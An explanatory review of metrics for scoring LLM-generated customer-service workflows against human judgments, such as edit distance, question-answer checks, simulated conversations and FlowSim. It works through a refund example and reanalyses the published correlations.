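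Embedding models take word order into account, but often not enough. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason. If a model places a text's vector close to the vector of each idea the text mentions, the text's vector is roughly the sum of those vectors, and a sum is the same in any order. For the refund workflow, the sum would include "shipped", "not shipped", "refund" and "membership level", but it would not show which condition belongs to which action.

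Extra training only partly fixes this. Ralev and colleagues trained four embedding models on sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. The training clearly lowered the similarity between a sentence and its negation. The gain was less definite when a description had moved from one noun to another, which is probably the case closest to A's mistake. All four models also became worse at finding relevant documents, three by 8 to 9 per cent and the fourth by 40 per cent.

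*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost identical in meaning. Eight of nine embedding models placed the original sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. One model gave the negation a similarity of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. Choubey and colleagues' formula would convert these to scores of 16.7 and 5.6, so the negation would score about three times as high as the paraphrase.

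That example is not typical of close paraphrases. Cao found that the original was closer to the paraphrase than to its negation in 77 per cent of sentence pairs that people had rated at least 0.8 out of 1 for similarity. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time.

Small changes also tend to have little effect on a long text's vector. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. A workflow is usually longer than a sentence, so one misplaced "not" may have even less effect.

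*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of agent systems that rely on similarity thresholds, suggests that the amount of rewording explains much of the problem. Reversals of meaning moved the embedding less than restatements did in all 180 cases, but restatements usually change far more words. When the audit accounted for this, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embedding models therefore register a reversal, but heavy rewording can outweigh it. Candidate B would probably score higher than a version of A that was also reworded throughout.

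### Edit distance

The edit distance is the smallest number of changes that would turn the predicted workflow into the reference. Choubey and colleagues allow three kinds of change: inserting a missing step, deleting an extra step and moving a step to a different position. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, matches the steps of the two workflows and counts the changes. The score is again one over the result:

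edit score = 1 ÷ number of edits

A step can't be corrected in place, so repairing Candidate A means deleting its third and fourth steps and inserting the right ones. That takes four edits and gives a score of 0.25. Candidate B needs three edits, one to delete the merged step and two to insert the separate ones, so it scores 0.33. The reworded steps need no edits as long as GPT-4o labels them as equivalent.

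Other counts are defensible. GPT-4o might count the swapped actions in A as one reordering and give a score of 1. It might also treat B's merged step as a wordy version of step 1, so that only step 2 needs inserting, and again give a score of 1. Either candidate could score better, depending on how the model counts.

The score also doesn't depend on the length of the workflow. A workflow that needs four edits would score 0.25 whether it has five steps or 40, although four edits would change much more of the shorter one. This could matter in practice because the references in *WorkflowPerturb* range from five steps to 41. One remedy is to divide the number of edits by the most that could be needed, which is the number required to delete every predicted step and insert every reference step, and then subtract the result from 1. That maximum is ten for Candidate A and nine for Candidate B, so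 A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.67.

A developer could also limit GPT-4o to deciding which steps match and leave the counting to an ordinary program. This would prevent counting errors, but the model could still match the wrong steps, and harmless changes in step order would still count as edits. Graph-matching scores, which compare the connections between steps, are one attempt to solve the ordering problem.

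### Step accuracy

For step accuracy, GPT-4o goes through the reference and labels each step according to whether the predicted workflow covers it correctly:

step accuracy = correctly covered reference steps ÷ all reference steps

Despite the similar name, this has nothing to do with StepAcc, the share of an LLM judge's labels that match human labels.

Candidate A covers steps 1, 2 and 5 correctly and scores 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60. Candidate B scores 1.00, because the labels are attached to the reference steps and one predicted step can cover two of them. Under the stricter rule in *WorkflowPerturb*, which assumes that each step corresponds to one tool call, B should score only 0.80.

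A's score depends on judging step 5 in isolation. Step 5's wording matches the reference, but in A the only customers who reach it are those whose items have not shipped. An LLM judge that counts mistakes inherited from earlier steps would also mark step 5 wrong, and A's score would fall to 0.40. Choubey and colleagues' definition allows either way of judging the step.

Steps with two parts cause a similar problem. Suppose a third candidate matches the reference except that it refuses the return for anyone who is not a gold member, without asking for a receipt. Step 5 is then half right, but GPT-4o must label it either correct or incorrect, so the candidate scores 1.00 or 0.80.

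Extra steps don't lower step accuracy, because the formula counts only the steps in the reference. If Candidate B ended with "Close the customer's account", its step accuracy would still be 1.00. Step accuracy therefore measures recall, the share of the required steps that are present, but not precision, the share of the predicted steps that belong there. A model could raise its score by listing every step that might be needed. Edit distance, however, penalises extra steps, because each one adds a deletion.

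### Likert-scale grading

Here GPT-4o reads both workflows and gives one grade from 1 to 100 for how well they match in structure and meaning. There is no formula, so nobody can calculate the grades for A and B by hand. Under the instruction, GPT-4o could give A an 85 because nearly all of its text matches the reference, or a 15 because no customer would get the right treatment.

This freedom lets a grader take off more marks for more serious errors, which step accuracy cannot do, but GPT-4o may not do so consistently. A more detailed prompt may help. The prompt in *WorkflowPerturb* has a grading scale from 0 to 5, four criteria (correctness, completeness, ordering and clarity) and example grades.

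The grading scale can affect how well LLM judges agree with humans. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs grade the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The average LLM grade agreed best with the average human grade on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Graders could use fractions on all three scales, so the result was not simply due to coarser scales having fewer options. The best scale varied by type of task.

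None of the items were workflows. LLMs gave consistent grades across the scales when they judged how similar two sentences were, but were much less consistent when they judged the quality of summaries or chatbot replies. Comparing a workflow with a reference resembles the sentence task, so LLMs may grade it consistently too, but weighing the seriousness of an error is more like judging quality.

Li and colleagues measured absolute agreement rather than correlation, so their finding matters most to a developer who sets a pass mark, such as 80 out of 100.

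### Question-answer checks

The last method turns the reference into questions about what comes next under each condition. Choubey and colleagues give the example of asking for the next step if the product has not shipped, to which the answer is to issue a refund. GPT-4o writes the questions and answers from the reference and then checks the predicted workflow against them:

question-answer score = questions answered correctly ÷ all questions

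The refund workflow yields six questions:

| Question | Answer in the reference | Answer in Candidate A |
|---|---|---|
| What is the first step? | Ask for the order ID | Same |
| What is the next step after asking for the order ID? | Check whether the item has shipped | Same |
| What is the next step if the item has not shipped? | Issue a refund | Ask for the membership level |
| What is the next step if the item has shipped? | Ask for the membership level | Issue a refund |
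| What is the next step if the customer is a gold member? | Approve the return | Same |
| What is the next step if the customer is not a gold member? | Ask for the receipt | Same |

Candidate A gets four of the six questions right and scores 0.67. Candidate B gets all six right if the marker is somewhat lenient. Its first step includes both the request for the order ID and the shipping check, so a strict marker could reject it as an answer to the first question.

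Each question states its condition, so GPT-4o is probably less likely to overlook it than when it labels a whole step. Each branch also gets its own mark, so GPT-4o would not have to decide whether half a step counts as correct. The candidate that refuses returns from ordinary members would get five of the six questions right and score 0.83. But steps with more branches count more towards the score, whether or not they are more important.

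The check catches only some added steps. A candidate that asked for a date of birth between the order ID and the shipping check would get the second question wrong. But a candidate that closed the customer's account after the return would lose no marks for it, because none of the six questions covers that stage. The score also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is. Candidate A gets two thirds of the marks even though it mishandles every case.

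A candidate can also lack the answer to a question. If it left out step 5, the last two questions would have no answer and should count as wrong. A language model might still answer that gold members get their returns approved, based on how such schemes usually work.

### The origin of question-answer checks in summarisation

Researchers first developed question-answer checks to evaluate automatic summaries. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) credits the idea to APES, a 2019 method that removed names from a reference summary and tested whether a model could fill in the blanks from another summary. The paper's own method, QAEval, picks noun phrases from the reference, not only names, and generates a question for each. A second model answers the questions using only the summary being evaluated, or returns nothing if the answer is missing.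 The score is the share of correct answers, as in the workflow check.

The questions determine what such a score covers. One author wrote 801 questions for 20 reference summaries and compared them with the facts listed for each summary in an established manual evaluation. Questions about basic noun phrases covered 91 per cent of those facts, whereas questions about names alone covered 57 per cent. Questions can still miss details within an answer. If the reference reports that a Turkish novelist was arrested, the question "Who was arrested?" does not test the nationality. Similarly, if a refund workflow required a receipt from the past 30 days, a lenient marker might accept "ask for the receipt".

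Other researchers used questions to check whether a summary was true to its source. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) compared a model's answers based on the summary with its answers based on the original article. *QuestEval* (2021) needed no human-written reference and let the model reply that a question was unanswerable.

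Choubey and colleagues cite *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) as the source of their approach, and Chien-Sheng Wu and Caiming Xiong worked on both studies. In one example in *QAFactEval*, an article reports that the Knicks beat the Rockets, but the summary says they beat the Bucks. The method takes "the Bucks" from the summary and generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" It then finds "the Rockets" in the article and gives a low score because the answers differ.

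Fabbri and colleagues changed the parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered most. The full version had a balanced accuracy of 77.5 per cent, which is the average of its success rates on accurate and inaccurate summaries. This fell to 67.0 per cent with the weakest question generator, 67.4 per cent without the two steps that deal with unanswerable questions, and 68.4 per cent when only exactly matching answers counted as correct. Changing the model that answered the questions never lowered balanced accuracy below 75.7 per cent.

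Deutsch and colleagues had reached a partly different conclusion, that the main bottlenecks were both answering the questions and checking the answers. Both teams used models that are now several years old, so the figures may not carry over to GPT-4o or its successors. Still, it seems sensible for a person to review the questions before using them, especially since each reference needs only one set of questions, however many predictions it is used to score.

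For the workflow check, Choubey and colleagues take their questions from the reference, as Deutsch and colleagues did, so they can find omissions but miss some additions. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri and colleagues instead take questions from the text under evaluation, which lets them find false statements but not omissions. A developer could run both checks. A question based on the prediction, such as "What happens after the return?", would show that closing the account is not in the reference.

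### What taking the reciprocal does to the scores

Dividing 1 by the number of edits makes higher scores better, but the score is undefined for a perfect prediction, which needs no edits. Choubey and colleagues give no rule for this case. Scoring a perfect prediction as 1 would tie it with a workflow that needs one edit. Adding 1 to the number of edits before dividing would avoid both problems. A perfect prediction would then score 1, a workflow that needs one edit 0.5, Candidate B 0.25 and Candidate A 0.20.

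The embedding score is also undefined for identical vectors, and it grows without limit as they approach each other. A similarity of 0.98 gives 50, 0.99 gives 100 and 0.999 gives 1,000, while raising the similarity from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts the score only from 1.25 to 1.43. In an average over many workflows, one workflow that is nearly identical to its reference can therefore outweigh all the others. Using the cosine similarity itself would avoid these problems.

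The reciprocals also affect how well the scores correlate with human ratings. In the made-up example below, each extra edit lowers the annotator's rating by one point, and so does each 0.05 increase in cosine distance.

| Annotator's rating | Edits | 1 ÷ edits | Cosine distance | 1 ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 9.1 |
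| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 4.8 |

The number of edits and the embedding distance both have a Pearson correlation of −1 with the ratings, because they rise linearly as the ratings fall. Taking reciprocals loses no information, but it changes the correlation to 0.90 for edits and 0.78 for the embedding score. Spearman's correlation is 1 for both reciprocals, because taking the reciprocal only reverses the ranking.

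Choubey and colleagues report how well each metric correlated with their annotators' judgments but do not name the type of correlation. If they used Pearson's, the reciprocals may have lowered the correlations for embedding similarity and edit distance, the two metrics that did worst.

### Four metrics that rely on the same model

GPT-4o counts the edits, labels the steps, gives the Likert grade, and writes and marks the questions. Only embedding similarity doesn't use a generative language model, though it still relies on a trained embedding model. The other four scores are therefore less independent than they look. If GPT-4o misses the moved "not" in Candidate A, it will find no edits, label all five steps correct and probably give a high grade. These metrics may therefore agree only because GPT-4o made the same mistake in each.

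The scores can also change when a developer changes the model or rewrites the prompt, so two papers that both report step accuracy may measure slightly different things. LLM judges may also favour their own output. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM judges gave unusually high scores to text they had written, and Choubey and colleagues used GPT-4o as one of the models that extracted workflows.

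Some of these mistakes are easier to find than others. A developer can ask GPT-4o to list its edits, step labels or answers and have a person check them against the two workflows. For Candidate A, checking the answers to the third and fourth questions would reveal the swapped conditions. With only a grade of 85 out of 100 or an embedding score, the person has no such details to check.

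## One study that compared all five metrics with human annotators

Choubey and colleagues applied all five metrics to the same workflows and compared the scores with those of two annotators. The comparison takes up about a page of an appendix, because their main interest was a sixth method, which scores a workflow by simulating conversations. The results first appeared in a February 2025 preprint, and the version that the Association for Computational Linguistics published that July has the same figures.

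### How the annotators scored the workflows

The study covers 11 types of customer problem (intents), such as a return or a disputed bill. Each intent had a reference workflow and four predicted ones, which gave 44 predictions to score.

One author wrote 141 questions and answers about the reference workflows, and a second author checked them. Two authors then separately marked whether each predicted workflow gave the right answer to each question. With four predictions per intent, each annotator made 564 judgements. A workflow's human score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Each workflow had about 13 questions, so changing one judgement moves its score by about eight percentage points.

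The annotators' kappa was 0.742. Choubey and colleagues also report an F1 score for each label, which is twice the number of answers that both annotators gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two of them used it. F1 was 0.937 for "correct" and 0.82 for "incorrect". They do not print the underlying counts, but the F1 scores are enough to recover them approximately:

| Annotators' labels | Answers |
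|---|---|
| Both marked the answer correct | About 391 |
| Both marked it incorrect | About 120 |
| They disagreed | About 53 |

These counts imply a kappa of about 0.76, slightly above the reported figure, so they may be off by a few answers.

The annotators therefore agreed on about 91 per cent of the answers. They agreed less about errors. Of the 173 answers that at least one annotator marked incorrect, both marked 120 (69 per cent) incorrect. Choubey and colleagues suggest that errors are hard to spot, even for people, because an annotator has to keep track of earlier steps and their outcomes.

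### Correlations with the human scores

The two annotators' scores for whole workflows had a correlation of 0.835. All five metrics did worse:

| Scorer | Correlation with human scores | Approximate 95 per cent interval | Two workflows in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 0.835 | 0.72 to 0.91 | 81% |
| Question-answer check | 0.708 | 0.52 to 0.83 | 75% |
| Likert-scale grading | 0.678 | 0.48 to 0.81 | 74% |
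| Step accuracy | 0.631 | 0.41 to 0.78 | 72% |
| Edit distance | 0.587 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 70% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.412 | 0.13 to 0.63 | 64% |

The intervals come from Fisher's transformation with 44 workflows. The last column estimates how often each scorer would put two randomly chosen workflows in the same order as the human scores do. It uses the formula ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, which holds for normally distributed scores. Embedding similarity is slightly closer to chance (50 per cent) than to a second annotator. The question-answer check and Likert-scale grading differ by only about one pair in a hundred.

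All of these correlations are for total workflow scores. Choubey and colleagues do not report whether any metric found the same errors as the annotators, so the table is of little help to someone who wants to repair a workflow.

### How certain the order is

The intervals for the top four metrics overlap almost entirely, but that does not rule out a real difference. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) recommends Williams's test for such comparisons, but Choubey and colleagues do not give the correlation between metrics that the test requires. It is still possible to calculate how high that correlation would have to be for the question-answer check's lead to be significant at the 5 per cent level:

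| Question-answer check compared with | Lead | Correlation needed between the two metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Likert-scale grading | 0.030 | About 0.99 |
| Step accuracy | 0.077 | About 0.94 |
| Edit distance | 0.121 | About 0.85 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.296 | About 0.1 |

A lead of 0.03 would be significant only if the question-answer check and Likert-scale grading gave almost identical scores. The lead over embedding similarity would be significant even with a much weaker correlation between the two metrics. They would correlate at about 0.29 even if they had nothing in common beyond what each shares with the human scores, and that is enough. The lead over step accuracy is probably not significant, and the lead over edit distance may or may not be.

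These calculations treat the 44 workflows as independent. They are not, because the four predictions for each intent share a reference workflow and a set of questions, and may well fail at the same difficult branch. In the extreme case, four predictions for one intent would provide no more information than one. The effective sample would then be 11, and the interval for the question-answer check would run from 0.19 to 0.92. The actual effective sample size is probably between 11 and 44.

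Williams's test also assumes normally distributed scores, as *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) points out. Two of the metrics clearly violate this assumption, because taking reciprocals gives a few near-perfect workflows very high scores.

Embedding similarity came last, and that result is fairly secure for the score as Choubey and colleagues define it. But they do not say which type of correlation they used, and if it was Pearson's, plain cosine similarity might have done better.

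Pooling all 11 intents can also distort the correlations. Some intents have many more branches than others, and models probably make more mistakes on them. A metric can correlate well with the annotators by giving all four predictions for a hard intent low scores, even if it cannot tell which of them is best. Pooling may instead lower the correlation for edit distance, which isn't adjusted for workflow length. A developer usually has several candidate workflows for one intent and wants to pick the best, so the share of same-intent pairs that each metric ordered correctly would have been more useful than the pooled correlation. The study contains 66 such pairs, six for each intent.

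### How much room the best metric has to improve

The two annotators' scores correlated at 0.835. If they differed only because of independent mistakes, a perfect metric would correlate at √0.835, or 0.91, with one annotator and at 0.95 with the mean of the two. Choubey and colleagues do not say whether they compared the metrics with one annotator or with the mean. Dividing by these maximum correlations raises the question-answer check's correlation from 0.708 to 0.77 if they used one annotator, or 0.74 if they used the mean. Embedding similarity's correlation rises from 0.412 to 0.45 or 0.43.

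Noise in the human labels therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall. Squaring the corrected correlations suggests that the question-answer check accounts for between 55 and 60 per cent of the real variation in the human scores. The ceiling is uncertain because there were only 44 workflows, and for a single annotator it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95.

The calculation also leaves out mistakes that the annotators shared. Both used the same 141 questions, so if no question covered an important branch, neither set of scores accounted for it. The ceiling is therefore lower, by an unknown amount, for a metric that measures a workflow's true quality rather than its score on these questions.

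### Whether the questions favoured the question-answer check

A more serious objection is that the human score and the question-answer check both measure the share of questions that a workflow answers correctly. Both therefore give more weight to steps with many branches and mostly ignore steps that should not be there. Their agreement may partly reflect what psychologists call common-method variance, which is variation that comes from the method of measurement rather than the thing being measured.

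If an otherwise correct refund workflow ended by closing the customer's account, neither an annotator with the six refund questions nor the question-answer check would take off marks. A Likert-scale grader that detected the extra step would correctly give the workflow a low grade, but this would lower the grader's correlation with the human scores.

A small bias could be enough to put the question-answer check in first place. If some quirk of the question format, unrelated to quality, correlated at 0.3 with the human scores and at 0.1 with the question-answer scores, it would add 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the correlation between them. That is the check's entire lead over Likert-scale grading. To explain its lead over embedding similarity, the quirk would have to correlate at about 0.54 with both sets of scores, which is much less plausible.

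The bias may have been limited. GPT-4o wrote its own questions for the metric, while an author wrote the ones for the annotators, so the two sets probably differed in wording and coverage. Likert-scale grading also came very close to the top without using any questions, which suggests that the human scores reflect much more than the question format. However, the annotators were among the study's authors, and its results table labels the question-answer check as the proposed metric, so independent annotators would have been more convincing.

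Choubey and colleagues used questions because annotators had often disagreed when they labelled steps directly. In a pilot on ten workflows, kappa for the direct labels was only 0.45. Labels that inconsistent would have made it hard to tell a good metric from a mediocre one.

The pilot does not establish that the questions raised kappa to 0.742, because it used a different sample of workflows and kappa depends on how common errors are. In the main study, the annotators marked about 26 per cent of answers incorrect. If they had marked only 9 per cent incorrect and still agreed on 91 per cent of answers, kappa would have been about 0.45, the same as in the pilot. Choubey and colleagues do not give the pilot's error rate. A rate that low seems unlikely for workflows extracted by language models, so the questions probably did help, but it is unclear how much.

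A fairer comparison would use human judgements that do not resemble any of the metrics. For example, annotators could choose which of two predicted workflows for the same intent they would rather give to an agent. Researchers could then check how often each metric agreed with those choices.

### Simulating whole conversations

Choubey and colleagues chose simulation over all five metrics as their main measure. For the refund workflow, it would work as follows:

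1. GPT-4o splits the reference into its three possible paths: the item has not shipped, it has shipped to a gold member, or it has shipped to someone else.
2. For each path, GPT-4o writes down what the customer knows and what the company's systems show.
3. It also writes down the correct outcome, such as a refund.
4. One bot plays the customer, and another plays an agent that follows the predicted workflow.
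5. GPT-4o reads the conversation and decides whether it ended in the correct outcome.

The workflow's score is the share of paths that succeed.

The main argument for simulation is that it reflects how much damage an error does. In Choubey and colleagues' example, three errors block ten, five and two of the ten scenarios, giving simulation scores of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. If the workflow had ten steps and each error spoiled one step, step accuracy would be 0.9 in all three cases. Candidate A, the refund workflow with the swapped conditions, would score 0 in simulation, 0.60 on step accuracy and 0.67 on the question-answer check.

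Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, found a similar gap between performance on single steps and on whole tasks. They trained four small language models on customer-service conversations and scored each model's next action, given a correct history. The average share of successful actions rose from 28.5 to 47.7 per cent. The models then had to continue from their own earlier actions in 77 workflows that required tools. The best model completed eight workflows, another completed three, and the other two none.

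Part of this gap arises because errors accumulate over a conversation. The best model got 54.6 per cent of single actions right, and a typical conversation needed six. If each action succeeded or failed independently, only 0.546⁶, or 2.6 per cent, of such conversations would be entirely right. The test also required tool calls to match the reference exactly, so it could reject valid alternatives. Laskar and colleagues used no human annotators, so their results support testing whole workflows but do not show which method agrees best with people.

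Simulation also has weaknesses. A predicted workflow that never verified the customer's identity might well pass, because an honest simulated customer would still get the correct refund. The score also counts every path equally, although some kinds of customer may be far more common than others. Choubey and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not penalise a workflow for splitting one step into several, and suggest using conversation length to choose between workflows with similar success rates.

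### Why the agreement figures cannot be ranked

To check the simulation, Choubey and colleagues had annotators list every path through 18 reference workflows. The annotators found 231. GPT-4o produced 230, of which 224 were correct, and it wrote complete and correct details for 219 of those. Its overall accuracy in preparing the simulations was therefore about 95 per cent (219 of 231).

Two annotators then judged whether 105 simulated conversations had succeeded. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.966, and the kappa between GPT-4o and the human labels was 0.922. Choubey and colleagues treat this as evidence that simulation agrees with people better than the five metrics do. The best of those metrics reached a correlation of 0.708.

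But 0.922 and 0.708 measure different things. The kappa measures agreement on yes-or-no judgements about single conversations, and the correlation compares percentage scores for whole workflows. The two statistics can differ even when they come from the same labels. In the study of the five metrics, the annotators' labels gave a kappa of 0.742 for single answers and a correlation of 0.835 for workflow totals.

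Comparing two workflows is also harder than judging a finished conversation, because the judge must follow conditions through several branches, not just check whether the customer got the right result. People agreed with each other almost perfectly about the conversations, so it is not surprising that GPT-4o agreed with them too.

Most importantly, the kappa of 0.922 measures agreement only on the last stage of the simulation. It shows that GPT-4o can recognise a successful conversation, but not that people rate workflows with high simulated success rates highest. Choubey and colleagues don't report how simulated success rates correlate with human scores for the same 44 workflows, which would allow a direct comparison between simulation and the five metrics.

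The simulation also has some noise. When the agent bot followed the reference workflows, which are correct by definition, it succeeded in about 97 per cent of cases, so a difference of two or three points between good workflows may mean very little.

### Simulated and real customers

A high kappa also does not show whether the simulated customers behave like real ones. In Choubey and colleagues' simulation, the customer bot is told to give only the information that the agent asks for, and it offers something else if it does not have that information. Real customers may misread the question, give the wrong order number or lose patience.

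Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents in retail and air travel. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give all the relevant information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to human customers from 0 to 100, the best model scored 76.0 and GPT-4o scored 71.2, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

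The choice of model for the simulated customer also matters. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5.

Seshadri and colleagues also had people in the United States try a smaller set of tasks. The agent succeeded with only 39.0 per cent of these human customers on tasks it had completed in three out of five simulated runs, and with 30.8 per cent on tasks it had failed in all five. Some of the difference on the failed tasks is probably chance, because the agent may have failed five times in a row through bad luck. Even so, simulated success rates poorly predicted how the agent would do with people.

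This may matter less for choosing between workflows, because the best one will still rank first if cooperative customers raise all the workflows' success rates by about the same amount. But a workflow that works only when customers are cooperative could outrank one that also works when they aren't, and neither study tested whether this happens.

### The dependence on GPT-4o

Four of the five metrics, and much of the simulation, used GPT-4o, which is no longer among the best judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 LLM judges on three general tests. GPT-4o ranked eighth on MT-Bench, with a kappa of 0.451, but 18th on both JudgeBench and RewardBench, with kappas of 0.309 and 0.745. None of these tests involves workflows, so the rankings are only a rough guide to how much a newer judge would help.

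A better judge could change the metrics' ranking as well as their scores. Step accuracy may improve the most, since a judge that seldom overlooked a step's condition might close the 0.077 gap between step accuracy and the question-answer check. The score for embedding similarity would stay the same.

Repeating the original scoring will soon be difficult. OpenAI plans to shut down the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o on its standard developer service on 14 January 2027, although some customers may be able to arrange to keep access. Choubey and colleagues printed their prompts for the simulation but not for the five metrics, so anyone who repeats the comparison will have to write new metric prompts, probably for a different judge.

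## Other comparisons of metrics with human ratings of written workflows

Other research teams have compared only one or two metrics with human judgments, each on a different kind of workflow: automations for business software, company procedures, software build scripts and everyday how-to instructions. Some of their correlations are higher than any that Choubey and colleagues found. But the teams also gave their human judges different tasks, so a higher correlation does not necessarily mean a better metric.

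### A structural score for low-code workflows

ServiceNow, a business software company, has built a tool that turns a written request into a low-code workflow, an automation assembled from ready-made steps. A user might ask for a workflow that finds every incident assigned to someone with an inactive account and passes it to that person's manager. In *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025) score the generated workflows with a metric called Flow Similarity (FlowSim).

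FlowSim treats a workflow as a tree, an idea that *Generating a Low-code Complete Workflow via Task Decomposition and RAG* (2024) borrows from the way programmers represent code. Each step is a node, and the steps inside a condition or a loop hang below it. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of changes that would turn the predicted tree into the reference tree, where a change inserts, deletes or relabels a node. Bechard, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *StarFlow*, give the formula:

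FlowSim = 1 − tree edit distance ÷ (nodes in the predicted tree + nodes in the reference tree)

A perfect prediction scores 1. Changes to a step cost more than changes to its inputs, such as the name of a database table.

To test the metric, Marquez Ayala's team randomly picked 30 of 108 requests and generated a workflow for each with their fine-tuned model. Experts from the company's quality engineering department rated each workflow from 0 (does not represent the request at all) to 10 (perfect).

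| What FlowSim compared | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only (the outline) | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Steps and their inputs | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The experts rated how well each workflow met the request, whereas FlowSim measures how close the workflow is to a reference. The ratings and FlowSim scores are therefore less likely to agree merely because they share a format, which was a concern with Choubey and colleagues' question-answer check. However, Marquez Ayala and colleagues do not report how closely the experts agreed with one another, so readers cannot calculate a human ceiling.

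### Why FlowSim may do better than edit distance on free text

FlowSim's correlation of 0.78 is higher than the 0.587 that edit distance reached in Choubey and colleagues' study, but some of the gap may be due to chance. With 30 workflows, the 95 per cent confidence interval for FlowSim's correlation runs from 0.58 to 0.89. A test for correlations from two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the difference is not statistically significant.

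Still, there are good reasons to expect a structural score to work better on low-code workflows. The main one is probably that their steps come from a fixed catalogue. A model cannot reword "issue a refund" or merge it with the step before, so a program can match steps by name. When steps are written in free text, GPT-4o has to match them and may get it wrong. FlowSim also adjusts for workflow length, unlike Choubey and colleagues' version of edit distance.

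The tree structure may help less than expected. Suppose that the refund workflow, its steps and its conditions make up 11 nodes, and that every change counts equally. Candidate A, which swaps the conditions for the refund and the membership question, needs two new labels and scores 1 − 2 ÷ 22, or 0.91. A workflow that leaves out the receipt request and its condition scores 0.90. Candidate A therefore scores higher, even though it mishandles every customer and the other workflow fails only those who are not gold members.

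The advantage of a fixed catalogue disappears if the model uses names that are not in it. Bechard and colleagues, who generated workflows from sketches, give the example of a model that calls a step "create_user" when the catalogue has "create_a_user" under a different heading. The prediction gets no credit, although a person would see at once which step it refers to. The tool that Marquez Ayala's team tested avoids much of this problem by looking up suitable steps and suggesting them to the model.

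FlowSim has other weaknesses, most of which Marquez Ayala and colleagues acknowledge. It compares each prediction with a single reference and requires the text of inputs to match exactly. It also misses some obvious faults, such as an "else" step without an "if". GPT-4o made structural errors of this kind in 17.3 per cent of its workflows for the 108 requests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had scored about the same, but GPT-4o fell clearly behind when the researchers scored such workflows as zero.

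The researchers used FlowSim to compare models, but the experts rated workflows from only one of them. The correlation of 0.78 suggests that FlowSim can distinguish that model's better workflows from its worse ones, but it does not show that people would rank GPT-4o and Gemini in the same order as FlowSim does.

Some newer structural metrics are more elaborate but have not been compared with human ratings. One, from *A Metric for Semantic Graph Matching of No-Code Workflows* (2026), compares the type, settings and connections of every step. Matejczyk and Aparício tested it on public workflows that they had altered themselves. Across 796 workflows, the correlation between the metric's distance and the number of alterations was 0.52, but within a typical single workflow it was 0.975. The pooled figure was lower partly because the workflows differed in size. FlowSim's 30 ratings came from 30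 different requests, so its correlation with human ratings may likewise understate how well it ranks several attempts at the same request.

### Matching predicted steps to a reference

*DRFLOW* uses free text, so its scoring depends on an LLM judge. Its agents read company documents, emails and chat messages, then predict the steps that apply to a particular user. GPT-4o compares the predicted steps with the reference and calculates recall (essentially step accuracy) and precision. The final F1 score combines the two, so it also penalises unnecessary steps.

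Three annotators did the same matching by hand for ten tasks. Two agents, both running on GPT-5.2, made predictions for each task, producing 250 predicted steps in all. The annotators could match each predicted step to one reference step or leave it unmatched, and were told to ignore differences in wording.

All three annotators made the same choice for 57.2 per cent of the steps, and at least two did for 97.6 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.663. These figures imply that two annotators agreed about 71 per cent of the time on average. Kappa is only slightly lower because annotators could choose from many reference steps, so chance agreement was only about 13 per cent.

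The judge's F1 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.883 with the annotators' average F1 scores, and the two differed by 0.063 on average. The correlation is strong but based on only 20 scores. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.72 to 0.95, or 0.57 to 0.97 if the two predictions for each task count as one observation.

An average difference of 0.063 is also fairly large compared with the 0.097 gap between the agents, which scored 0.639 and 0.542 with GPT-5.2 over the benchmark's 50 original tasks. Random errors mostly cancel over 50 tasks, but a judge that consistently scored one agent's style too high would still distort the comparison.

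The correlation is also measured on whole workflows, and *DRFLOW* does not report how often the judge made the same choice as the annotators on the 250 individual steps. The annotators did not check the benchmark's separate scores for order and conditions. Candidate A contains all the actions in the refund workflow, so an annotator who ignored the conditions could match all five steps and give it a perfect F1 score.

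### Word overlap and LLM judges on build scripts

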